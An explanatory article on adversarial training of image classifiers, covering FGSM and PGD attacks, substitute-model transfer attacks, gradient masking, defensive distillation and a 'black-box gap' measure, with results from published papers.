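# Adversarial training under black-box attack, and whether its robustness comes from gradient masking

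## Adversarial training, transfer attacks and gradient masking

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models resistant to inputs that an attacker has altered to fool them. During training, developers attack the model and train it to label the altered inputs correctly. Models trained this way hold up much better than ordinary ones, but they still fail on some altered inputs, including some that the attacker prepared on a different model without looking inside the target. Since 2016 researchers have argued about what these failures mean. The training may work but be imperfect, or it may leave most of the errors in place and distort the gradients, the slopes that attackers follow to find them, so that the model only looks robust.

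### Adversarial examples and the budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model misclassifies it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. Take an image $x$, stored as pixel values between 0 and 1, with the correct label $y$. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, one small number per pixel value. The limit on $\delta$ is the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, usually the largest change allowed to any one pixel:

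$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

A robustness figure can be interpreted only alongside its budget, $\varepsilon$. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports an attack that changed the label GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave to a photograph with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ an attacker can turn every image into the same gray square, so no classifier can beat guessing. Researchers often use 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in nearly pure black and white, and 8/255 (about 0.031) for CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes.

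Real attackers do not have to limit how much they change an image's pixels. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but defend testing models under such a limit, arguing that a model that fails there will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

### FGSM and PGD

To find a harmful $\delta$, the attacker needs to know which direction to change the input $x$ in. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong the model, with parameters $\theta$, is about $x$ when the right answer is $y$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss, whereas an attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and adjusts $x$ to raise it. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter.

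The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient at each pixel, so every pixel moves by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss. The paper's explanation of why such a crude step works starts from a linear model. If a unit has $n$ input weights of average size $m$, the step shifts its output by about $\varepsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of pixels, and images have thousands, even though no pixel moves by more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the method made an undefended digit network misclassify 89.4% of test images.

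Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the idea in small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than $\varepsilon$ back to that limit. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, it can follow a curved loss where FGSM's single step overshoots. Attackers usually start PGD from a random point within $\varepsilon$ of the original image.

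To test how strong an attack PGD is, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The runs ended in many different places, but at very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better. They did not rule out isolated points of much higher loss that gradients do not lead to, and the dispute over gradient masking is about such points.

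### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a single optimization problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[W_\theta(x, y)\big], \qquad W_\theta(x, y) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

$W_\theta(x, y)$, the inner maximum, represents an attacker choosing the allowed $\delta$ that makes the loss on a given image as large as possible. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over images and labels drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the developer chooses the parameters that minimize the average. If the worst-case loss were close to zero for every image, no adversarial example within the budget would exist.

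Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers use an attack to approximate it. For each batch of training images, they run the attack on the current model and update $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered images. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization, says that an update computed at the true worst case lowers the worst-case loss. Its conditions do not strictly hold here because the networks are not differentiable everywhere and the attack finds only an approximate worst case, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments showing that the loss still fell.

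The two main kinds of adversarial training differ in the attack they use. Single-step adversarial training makes each altered image with one gradient step, typically using FGSM, and needs little computation. Multi-step adversarial training uses several gradient steps, typically with PGD, and needs several times as much computation. Goodfellow and colleagues used single-step training, weighting ordinary and altered images equally, and cut their digit network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

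When an attack replaces the maximum, the training loss can fall either because the model now handles every $\delta$ in the budget or because the model has changed so that the attack no longer finds the perturbations that cause high loss. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that single-step training admits both solutions. The loss on the training attack is equally low in both cases, so testing with that attack cannot distinguish them.

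### White-box and black-box access

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. The attacker's knowledge matters most in this dispute. A white-box attacker, as Tramèr and colleagues formally define it, knows the training procedure, the architecture, the training data, the final parameters, and even the random numbers used in training. With the parameters, the attacker can compute gradients and run FGSM or PGD directly on the target.

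A black-box attacker lacks the target model's parameters. Some black-box attackers can query the target with inputs of their choice and see either the label alone or the probabilities as well. Others cannot query it and must prepare their adversarial examples entirely on a model of their own. Both kinds may know what defense the target uses. Security engineers generally insist on assuming that they do, since a defense that works only while its design stays secret tends not to work for long.

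### Why adversarial examples transfer

An adversarial example that fools one network often fools another with a different architecture and different training data, and the two networks often give it the same wrong label. An attacker can therefore prepare examples on one model and use them against another.

The linear account of FGSM suggests why adversarial examples transfer between models. If a model behaves almost linearly around an image, its adversarial examples fill a broad region rather than scattered pockets, and any large enough perturbation that points roughly along the gradient will fool it. Two models that learned the same task from similar data have similar weights, so their gradients point in similar directions and the same perturbations harm both. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by running two simpler classifiers on adversarial examples built on a deep network. Where both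 models erred, a linear classifier chose the deep network's wrong label 84.6% of the time. A classifier built from radial basis functions, which respond only near particular points and are far from linear, did so 54.3% of the time. They claimed only that linearity explains a significant share of transfer, which seems about right for the evidence.

Adversarial training weakens transfer attacks. Mądry and colleagues found that using larger networks and training against stronger attacks both made transferred examples less effective. With larger networks, they also observed that the gradients of the source and target models became less correlated.

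### Running a transfer test

Carlini and colleagues recommend running transfer attacks from a source model as similar to the target as possible and trained on the same data, with an undefended version of the target as the obvious candidate. They also suggest using a strongly adversarially trained model as a source, and generating examples that fool several source models at once. But Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks on adversarially trained models were stronger when the source had a different architecture from the target, so testing only with similar models may miss the strongest attack.

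An attacker who has no suitable source model can train one. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) sent inputs to a target model, recorded the labels it returned, and trained a substitute model to reproduce them.

The tester then runs a white-box attack on each source, within the same $\varepsilon$ that applies to the target. The attack should aim for examples that the source misclassifies with high confidence, since these are more likely to transfer to the target. The tester should also include single-step attacks. PGD, which is iterative, is more effective against the source itself, but Tramèr and colleagues report that examples from iterative attacks transfer less often.

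Next the tester feeds the finished examples to the target without further adjustment. The share that the target gets wrong is the black-box success rate. Finally, the tester runs a white-box attack on the target, with the same test images and the same budget, and compares the two success rates.

### Gradient masking

Papernot and colleagues coined the term gradient masking for defenses that leave a model without useful gradients. Adversarial examples still exist near the input, but the gradient does not lead to them. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, counts gradients as masked if they are too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction, whether or not the defender intended this. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still lists masking among the most common reasons why a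 defense looks effective and then breaks.

A picture with a single pixel is enough to show the mechanism. Let $x$ be the pixel's brightness, and suppose the correct label is "dark" for anything below 0.7. If the input is $x = 0.43$ and the budget is $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker may choose any brightness from 0.33 to 0.53, and the correct label is "dark" throughout that range.

The defended model first rounds the brightness up to the next tenth, a staircase function that Goodfellow used for a similar purpose. It then computes the probability of "dark" from the rounded value $h(x)$:

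$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,20\,(h(x) - 0.55)}}, \qquad h(x) = \frac{\lceil 10x \rceil}{10}.$$

At brightness 0.43, the rounded value is 0.5 and the model gives "dark" probability 0.73, which is correct. Small changes in brightness leave the rounded value at 0.5, so the loss, $-\ln p(x)$, is flat there and its gradient is zero. FGSM adds $\varepsilon$ times the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so the input doesn't change. PGD started from the input doesn't change it either, however many steps it takes. But at brightness 0.53, the rounded value is 0.6, the probability of "dark" drops to 0.27, and the model is wrong.

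Now let the attacker train a substitute that does no rounding and has learned a slightly different boundary:

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,15\,(x - 0.52)}}.$$

Its loss slopes upward at 0.43, so FGSM on the substitute moves the input to 0.53, and the defended model misclassifies the result.

| Brightness | Defended model: probability of "dark" | Defended model: slope of loss | Substitute: probability of "dark" | Substitute: slope of loss |
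|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 (input) | 0.73 | 0 | 0.79 | 3.1 |
| 0.53 (edge of budget) | 0.27 | 0 | 0.46 | 8.1 |

*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) illustrates the same situation with a curve that is flat around the training points and a substitute model's curve that is not. It concludes that a transfer attack can evade any defense that makes errors harder to find without removing them.

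The one-pixel example makes random starts look more effective than they are on real images. A random starting point would land in the stretch above 0.5 where the model errs about 15% of the time, so PGD with twenty random starts would almost certainly find the error. In an image with thousands of pixel values, random noise mostly cancels out and finds far fewer errors.

The white-box attacker could also have succeeded without a substitute. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, developed a technique for such cases that runs the model normally but computes the gradient as if the rounding left its input unchanged. In the example this gives a slope of about 5.4, and FGSM goes straight to the error at 0.53.

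Athalye and colleagues also coined the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that a defense's design necessarily causes. The staircase is a clear case. Other designs mask gradients by adding randomness when the model runs, or by chaining so many computations together that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The designer need not have intended the masking. The term doesn't cover masking that a network learns. An adversarially trained network is usually built from ordinary layers, with no rounding or added randomness, so if its gradients mislead an attacker, training made them misleading, and this counts as gradient masking but not as obfuscated gradients in the original sense.

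### The black-box gap

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. For example, they can ignore the model's parameters, train a substitute and run a transfer attack. The best white-box attack on any model therefore succeeds at least as often as the best black-box attack.

Evaluators run a particular white-box attack, such as PGD with 20 steps, rather than the best possible one. If a transfer attack beats it, a stronger attack was available, so the measured robust accuracy (the share of test inputs still classified correctly under attack) must be too high. This doesn't prove that the gradients are masked. PGD might have fallen short because it took too few steps or steps of the wrong size, and FGSM alone is a very weak baseline for the comparison. Carlini and colleagues regard it as strong evidence of masking when attacks that use no gradients outperform attacks that do,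 but they also advise checking whether doubling the number of steps helps and examining the images on which only the black-box attack succeeds. Athalye and colleagues treat better black-box results as one of five warning signs.

To quantify the comparison, we define the black-box gap as the success rate of the strongest black-box attack tried minus that of the white-box attack it is compared with, on the same model and budget.

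$$\text{black-box gap} = s_{\text{black}} - s_{\text{white}}$$

Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 photographs with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. It mislabels 120 without an attack and 400 under PGD, so its developers report a robust accuracy of 60%. Under the best of several transfer attacks, it mislabels 520. The gap in error rate is 52% − 40%, or +12 percentage points, and the true robust accuracy cannot exceed 48%. It is probably lower, because the two attacks will not fool the model on exactly the same images. If the model mislabels 310 photographs under both attacks, it mislabels 210 only under transfer and 90 only under PGD. That makes 610 mislabeled under at least one attack, which leaves a robust accuracy of 39%. The 210 are the ones worth studying, because PGD could have found these errors but did not.

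Suppose instead that transfer had caused only 250 errors, making the gap −15 points. The attack would still have added 130 errors to the 120 that were already there. But black-box success alone is not a sign of masking, because an imperfect model has real adversarial examples within the budget, and an attacker with a similar model will find some of them.

Developers often cite a negative gap as support for their defenses. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), for instance, takes the weakness of black-box attacks on its models as an indication that the models' gradients are reliable. This inference is weaker than the one from a positive gap, because a badly chosen source model also produces a negative gap. Carlini and colleagues also warn that completely ineffective defenses may pass every check on their list.

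The size of the gap matters as well as its sign, because masking comes in degrees. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues against treating masking as a yes-or-no property and proposes several metrics for its extent. It is harder to decide how large a gap should count as masking, and small positive gaps are especially hard to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues found one in their digit networks. Their undefended network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples built on itself and 40.9% of those built on its adversarially trained counterpart, a gap of −48.5 points. The adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9% of examples built on itself and 19.6% of those built on the undefended network, a gap of +1.7. Tramèr and colleagues later cited this small gap as an early hint that adversarial training might leave models open to black-box attack. But the white-box attack was FGSM,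 the same single-step attack the network had trained against, and a stronger white-box attack might have closed the gap.

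## Digit classifiers attacked through a substitute model

Goodfellow and colleagues' digit network had an error rate of 17.9% on its own FGSM examples and 19.6% on transferred ones. The 1.7-point gap amounts to 170 of MNIST's 10,000 test images. They stressed how much more robust adversarial training had made the network and did not comment on the gap.

Part of that difference may come from a flaw in the white-box test. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and a network trained on FGSM examples can learn to recognize the label from the pattern of the perturbation. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) named this effect label leaking in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* and tested the digit network for it. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, where the effect was largest, the network got 79 of the 10,000 images right only because the attack had used the true label. Leaking therefore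 lowered the white-box attack's measured success rate by at most 0.8 points, less than half of the difference.

The 19.6% figure is also evidence that the training made the network more robust. Goodfellow and colleagues built those examples on the undefended network, without using the trained network's gradients, so masked gradients cannot have lowered the figure. Some of the drop from the undefended network's 89.4% occurred because adversarial examples fool a different network less often than the one they were built on. The paper doesn't report how many of the examples would have fooled a second undefended network, so how much of the drop the training caused is unknown.

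### Training the substitute

Papernot and colleagues, studying practical black-box attacks, found much larger gaps. Their attacker sees only the labels the target returns and starts training the substitute on a small set of images, such as ten of each digit.

A hundred labeled images are too few to copy a classifier. Papernot and colleagues tried adding queries chosen with random noise, but the substitutes did not learn from them. What worked was using the half-trained substitute to choose the next queries:

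$$S_{\rho+1} = \big\{\, x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_{O(x)}(x)\big) : x \in S_\rho \,\big\} \cup S_\rho .$$

Here $S_\rho$ is the set of images after $\rho$ rounds, $O(x)$ is the label the target gave $x$, $F_{O(x)}$ is the substitute's score for that label, and $\lambda$ is a step size, usually 0.1. Each round adds a copy of every image, shifted in a direction in which the substitute's score changes quickly. The target's labels for these copies help the substitute learn the target's decision boundaries. The attacker then retrains the substitute and repeats the process. Since each round doubles the set, six rounds turn 100 images into 6,400.

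An inaccurate substitute can still produce effective adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues attacked a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. The resulting substitute labeled 67.00% of test digits correctly, but MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72% of the FGSM examples built on it at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. A substitute that started from 150 MNIST test images was 81.20% accurate, and MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the examples built on it.

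### Adversarial training at two budgets

Papernot and colleagues then tested the same attack on defended models. They first tried to defend a model hosted by Google, but the service did not let them generate new adversarial examples at each training step, so they added a large number of examples infrequently instead. The attack succeeded every time. They did not consider this a proper test of adversarial training, so they trained digit networks on their own machines, generating new FGSM examples after every batch. They also used FGSM for the white-box and black-box attacks.

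| Training ε | Attack ε | White-box success on target | White-box success on substitute | Black-box success on target | Black-box gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 94.91% | 38.54% | +28.4 |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 99.75% | 71.25% | +28.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 93.55% | 1.31% | +0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 99.48% | 10.30% | −19.3 |

After adversarial training with perturbations of size 0.15, the network was far more vulnerable to an attacker with a rough copy of it than to one with the network itself. At an attack budget of 0.3, the attacker with the copy caused errors on 38.54% of the images, so at least that many could be misclassified within the budget. A single step along the network's own gradient caused about a quarter as many errors.

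With training at 0.3, the large positive gap disappeared. At an attack budget of 0.3, neither attack achieved much, since digit networks of this kind misclassify close to 1% of unaltered images anyway. The gap of 0.4 points is too small to settle anything by itself. At an attack budget of 0.4, the white-box attack did much better, so the network's own gradient was more useful for finding its errors than the substitute's.

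Papernot and colleagues concluded that making a model robust to small or infinitesimal perturbations is a form of gradient masking, which an attacker can get around with a substitute, while making it robust to larger, finite perturbations prevents the black-box attack. The table supports a weaker conclusion. A budget of 0.15 lets the attacker move each pixel by 38 of its 255 brightness levels, which is far from infinitesimal. Papernot and colleagues also did not report an attack on the 0.15 network at 0.15, so both of the large positive gaps come from attacks at least twice the size of those the network was trained on.

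Holding the attack fixed and varying the training is more informative. Elsewhere in the paper, Papernot and colleagues attacked an undefended digit network at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, and the best of nine substitutes succeeded 75.74% of the time. At the same budget, black-box success was 71.25% after adversarial training at 0.15 and 10.30% after training at 0.3. The networks may have differed in other ways, but training at 0.15 gave almost no protection against transfer, while training at 0.3 gave a great deal. Testing with white-box FGSM alone would have made the 0.15 network look much more robust than it was.

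### Defensive distillation

To confirm their conclusion, Papernot and colleagues ran the same attack on defensive distillation, the other leading defense of the time. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, had introduced it as a way to make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. It alters the network's last step, which turns a score $z_i$ for each class into a probability:

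$$f_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l(x)/T}} .$$

The number $T$, called the temperature, is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The developer trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. The developer then trains a second network at the same temperature, using those probabilities in place of the correct labels. Before using the second network, the developer sets $T$ back to 1.

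On MNIST, defensive distillation reportedly reduced the success rate of an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels from 95.89% to 0.45%. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, added a test with FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, whose success rate fell from 88.03% to under 1.5% at a temperature of 100.

The reset to $T = 1$ explains much of this. While training at $T = 100$, the network learns scores about 100 times larger than usual, because the formula divides them by 100. After the reset, the formula no longer shrinks them. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's score would normally lead by 5. The wrong class would then have a probability of about 0.7%, and the loss would have a usable gradient. With a lead of 500, the wrong class's probability is about $10^{-217}$, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient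 becomes zero too, and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues themselves measured gradients that had shrunk by a factor of up to $10^{30}$ and gave this as the reason the defense worked.

The substitute attack worked against distillation at every temperature Papernot and colleagues tried (5, 10 and 100), even though white-box FGSM failed. The substitute was trained on the distilled network's labels but without distillation, so its gradients were intact.

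A white-box attacker could repair the gradient directly. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that distillation had raised the average size of the scores from 5.8 to 482. They divided the scores by $T$ before computing the gradient, made two other small changes to the few-pixel attack, and succeeded on 96.4% of images. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, though they warned that they had tuned it for the distilled one. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they then reached 100% success with new attacks on both kinds of network. They also broke distillation by transferring examples that the source network misclassified with high confidence.

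Distillation was therefore a clear case of gradient masking, with little or no robustness left once the attacker had a usable gradient. This confirms only half of what Papernot and colleagues concluded, that a substitute can defeat a defense that works by shrinking gradients near the training images. Their only evidence for the other half, that training on larger perturbations really removes errors, was the two rows of the table with training at 0.3.

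### The claim of accidental gradient masking

In their November 2016 survey, *SoK*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues still treated the two defenses separately, discussing distillation under gradient masking and adversarial training under defenses against larger perturbations. They criticized adversarial training for preparing a model only for the attacks it has trained on.

Three months later, *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), an OpenAI blog post whose six authors included Goodfellow and Papernot, dropped this distinction and stated that adversarial training and defensive distillation both "accidentally perform a kind of gradient masking." The reason it gave was that transferred examples often fool a model trained in either way when a direct attack would fail. According to the post, this suggests that both methods do more to flatten the model and remove its gradient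 than to make it classify more points correctly.

The post gives no figures for this claim, but it cites the black-box paper, which Goodfellow and Papernot also co-wrote. The claim fits the network trained at 0.15 but not the one trained at 0.3. When the first network was attacked at 0.3, white-box FGSM mostly failed and transfer did much better. On the second, both attacks failed at 0.3, and the white-box attack did better at 0.4.

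The post's example of gradient masking is a classifier that hides its probabilities and returns only the most likely label. The attacker loses the gradient, but every image that fooled the classifier before still fools it. Training at $\varepsilon = 0.15$ comes close to this case, since it barely reduced black-box success at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. Training at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ does not resemble it, because most of the transferred examples stopped working.

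The proposed mechanism is also doubtful for adversarial training. Flattening a model does not stop FGSM, which still takes a full-sized step unless the gradient is zero or rounds to zero, as it does with distillation. If FGSM fails on an adversarially trained network that has nonzero gradients and misclassifies nearby inputs, a likelier reason than flatness is that the gradient points in the wrong direction. This is still gradient masking, but not the kind the post describes.

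### Stronger tests of single-step training

All the white-box attacks in the table were single-step, so the +28-point gaps might have shrunk or vanished if Papernot and colleagues had used PGD. The low figures for the network trained at 0.3 are no more reliable. Mądry and colleagues later trained digit networks on FGSM examples at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and found that they had no robustness against PGD. They attributed this to label leaking, in which the network overfits to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces at large budgets. If the network in the table was like theirs, its 0.91% white-box error rate is almost no evidence of how robust it was.

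The 1.31% black-box figure also depends on the source model. Tramèr and colleagues trained five digit networks on FGSM examples with a perturbation size of 0.3, then attacked them with perturbations of the same size, using undefended networks with several architectures as sources. They also tried a second white-box attack, which takes a small random step before the FGSM step and keeps the total perturbation within 0.3.

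| Adversarially trained network | White-box FGSM | White-box FGSM after random step | Best transferred FGSM | Gap to plain FGSM (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2% | 14.8% | 10.7% | +8.5 |
| B, with input dropout | 11.6% | 11.1% | 8.9% | −2.7 |
| B, without input dropout | 4.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% | +13.6 |
| C | 3.7% | 17.1% | 29.3% | +25.6 |
| D | 25.5% | 47.5% | 32.1% | +6.6 |

Input dropout hides a random part of each image during training, which Tramèr and colleagues believe helped by making the training examples more varied. The other four networks all had positive gaps, at the same training and attack budgets where Papernot and colleagues had found only +0.4. The weakest of the 25 transferred attacks, at 4.9%, did better than the 1.31% that Papernot and colleagues had reported. The networks and training details differed, so this is not a strict replication, but the results suggest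 that Papernot and colleagues' substitute was a poor source of attacks on that target.

Adding the random step raised white-box success above the best transferred attack on three of the four networks with positive gaps. Gradients computed a short distance from the original image were therefore useful to the attacker, although those computed at the image itself had been misleading. On the fourth, network C, the best transferred attack's success rate was still 12.2 points higher. Before adversarial training, FGSM on network C reached 25% of the loss that a strong iterative attack could reach, and afterwards it reached about 0%. This drop would be expected if the network had learned to make FGSM ineffective, an unwanted solution that single-step training allows.

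For digit networks trained on FGSM examples, the OpenAI post was therefore more accurate than its own evidence could show. Papernot and colleagues were too optimistic about training at ε = 0.3, because a weak white-box attack and a transfer attack from a weak source model can both fail on the same network, leaving almost no gap between their success rates. But the post's claim covered adversarial training in general, while the experiments behind it had trained only on single-step examples. Mądry and colleagues published their results on training with PGD four months later.

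## ImageNet models trained on single-step attacks

ImageNet contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and classifying them is much harder than reading digits. In 2016, researchers could not yet make multi-step training work at that scale, so they used single-step training. Tramèr and colleagues mainly studied ImageNet models and attacked the digit networks as a side check. On the ImageNet models, they directly measured how single-step training had distorted the gradients.

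### Kurakin and colleagues' inference

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, in batches of 32 photographs, half of them adversarial. They drew each adversarial photograph's perturbation budget at random from 0 to 16/255, because a network trained at one fixed budget was robust only at that budget.

FGSM turned out to be a poor choice of training attack. After training with it, the network correctly labeled 87.0% of FGSM examples at $\varepsilon = 16/255$ but only 76.6% of unaltered photographs. The cause was label leaking, which had affected under 1% of images on the digit network. The effect vanished with multi-step attacks, probably because their output is more varied, and with attacks that do not use the true label. Kurakin and colleagues therefore switched to Step-LL, a single step toward the class that the network considers least likely, $y_{LL}$:

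$$x' = x - \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big).$$

Training with Step-LL protected the network against that attack but gave almost no protection against a 20-step version of it. At 16/255, the training raised accuracy under Step-LL from 29.5% to 73.9% and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by less than one point. The network was again less accurate on attacked photographs than on unaltered ones, as it should be. Under the 20-step attack, its accuracy fell to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network.

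Kurakin and colleagues expected the network to do better against black-box attackers. They built examples on one undefended model and found that, of those that fooled it, 47–59% of the FGSM examples also fooled another model, compared with only 9–15% of the examples from the 20-step attack. The multi-step examples that defeated the trained network therefore rarely transferred, while it seemed to resist the single-step examples that transferred more often. They concluded that the poor transfer of multi-step examples "provides indirect robustness against black box adversarial attacks."

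Every target in these transfer tests was undefended. The argument relies on the assumption that a network that resists single-step examples built from its own gradient will also resist those built from another model's gradient. That assumption fails if training has made the network's own gradient misleading.

### Two solutions to the single-step objective

Tramèr and colleagues, who included Kurakin and Goodfellow, showed why training might do this. With FGSM in place of the inner maximum, the training objective becomes

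$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta, x'_\theta, y)\big], \qquad x'_\theta = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The parameters $\theta$ appear twice, once in the loss and once in the attack, which is why a sufficiently flexible network has two solutions open to it. In the robust solution, no allowed perturbation does much harm:

$$L(\theta, x'_\theta, y) \;\approx\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; 0 .$$

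In the other solution, which Tramèr and colleagues call a degenerate minimum, harmful perturbations remain but the single step misses them:

$$L(\theta, x'_\theta, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

FGSM approximates the loss as linear from $x$ to the edge of the budget. If the loss curves sharply near $x$, the gradient at $x$ is a poor predictor of the loss farther away. Tramèr and colleagues compare this outcome to reward hacking, in which a system meets its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

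The degenerate minimum is also different from label leaking. Switching to Step-LL removed label leaking because Step-LL does not use the true label, but a network can still make Step-LL's gradient misleading.

This is not ordinary overfitting either, in which a network learns to resist one kind of example that still fools other networks. An undefended Inception ResNet v2, a related and larger classifier, misclassified 19.6% of unaltered photographs, 38.0% of Step-LL examples built on an undefended Inception v3, and only 30.8% of those built on Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained Inception v3. The trained network's gradient thus produced weaker examples even against a network that had no defense.

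### Measuring the distortion

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether the trained network's gradient is misleading by comparing single-step and multi-step attacks on the same network. Poor transfer from the trained network doesn't prove this, since two networks' gradients can differ for other reasons. Step-LL reached on average 19% of the multi-step attack's loss on an undefended Inception v3 and 7% on the trained version. For Inception ResNet v2, the same training reduced this approximation ratio from 17% to 8%. The true maximum loss may be higher than the multi-step attack found, so all four ratios may be too high.

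They also compared the directions of the two perturbations using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average fell from 0.13 on the undefended Inception v3 to 0.02 on the adversarially trained one. If both attacks moved every pixel value by the full budget, they would agree on whether to raise or lower 56.5% of the values at a similarity of 0.13 and 51% at 0.02, compared with 50% by chance.

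A flat loss could also make a gradient useless, and flattening was the mechanism that OpenAI's blog post had proposed three months earlier. The size of the gradient separates the two explanations. Write $g$ for the gradient at $x$. For small perturbations,

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + g \cdot \delta ,$$

and FGSM makes the last term as large as the budget allows, $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. If the loss were flat around $x$, the entries of $g$ would be close to zero and the gradient would be short. Tramèr and colleagues found the opposite. The gradient's average norm, or length, was 0.10 in the undefended network and 0.17 in the trained one. The loss was steeper at the image itself, yet a full step along the slope achieved less of the possible increase, so the slope must change within the budget. An average can hide some images with flat surroundings, but flatness cannot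 be the general explanation. Plots of the trained network's loss around individual photographs also showed sharp bends close to the image.

The distortion varied from image to image. For 500 correctly classified photographs, Tramèr and colleagues searched for mutually perpendicular perturbations that were aligned with the gradient and fooled the network. At budgets of about 10/256 and above, they found none for roughly 80% of the photographs on the adversarially trained network, and more than 90 perturbations each for most of the rest. Multi-step attacks succeed on nearly every photograph, so the 80% were still vulnerable, but their gradients did not point toward the errors.

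### A random step before the gradient step

If the misleading bends lie close to the image, an attacker can move away from it before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues' R+FGSM, the attack they also used on the digit networks, spends part of the budget, $\alpha$, on a random step and the rest on a gradient step:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big), \qquad x' = \tilde{x} + (\varepsilon - \alpha) \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\tilde{x}} L(\theta, \tilde{x}, y)\big).$$

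$\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ is random noise, so its sign moves each pixel value up or down with equal probability. No value moves by more than $\alpha + (\varepsilon - \alpha) = \varepsilon$ in total, and the attack still computes only one gradient. The version for ImageNet, R+Step-LL, replaces the second step with one toward the least likely class:

$$x' = \tilde{x} - (\varepsilon - \alpha) \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\tilde{x}} L(\theta, \tilde{x}, y_{LL})\big).$$

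If the loss were perfectly linear, the random step would weaken the attack. FGSM would raise the loss by $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, but R+FGSM would raise it by only $(\varepsilon - \alpha) \sum_i |g_i|$ on average, because the random step lowers the loss as often as it raises it. With $\alpha = \varepsilon/2$, the value Tramèr and colleagues used, R+FGSM would raise the loss half as much as FGSM. But adding the random step made Step-LL stronger on all five ImageNet models they tested, including the three undefended ones, so the loss is somewhat nonlinear near images even without adversarial training. The random step raised the error rate from 69.6% to 80.0% on the undefended Inception v3 and from 26.6% to 64.8% on the adversarially trained version.

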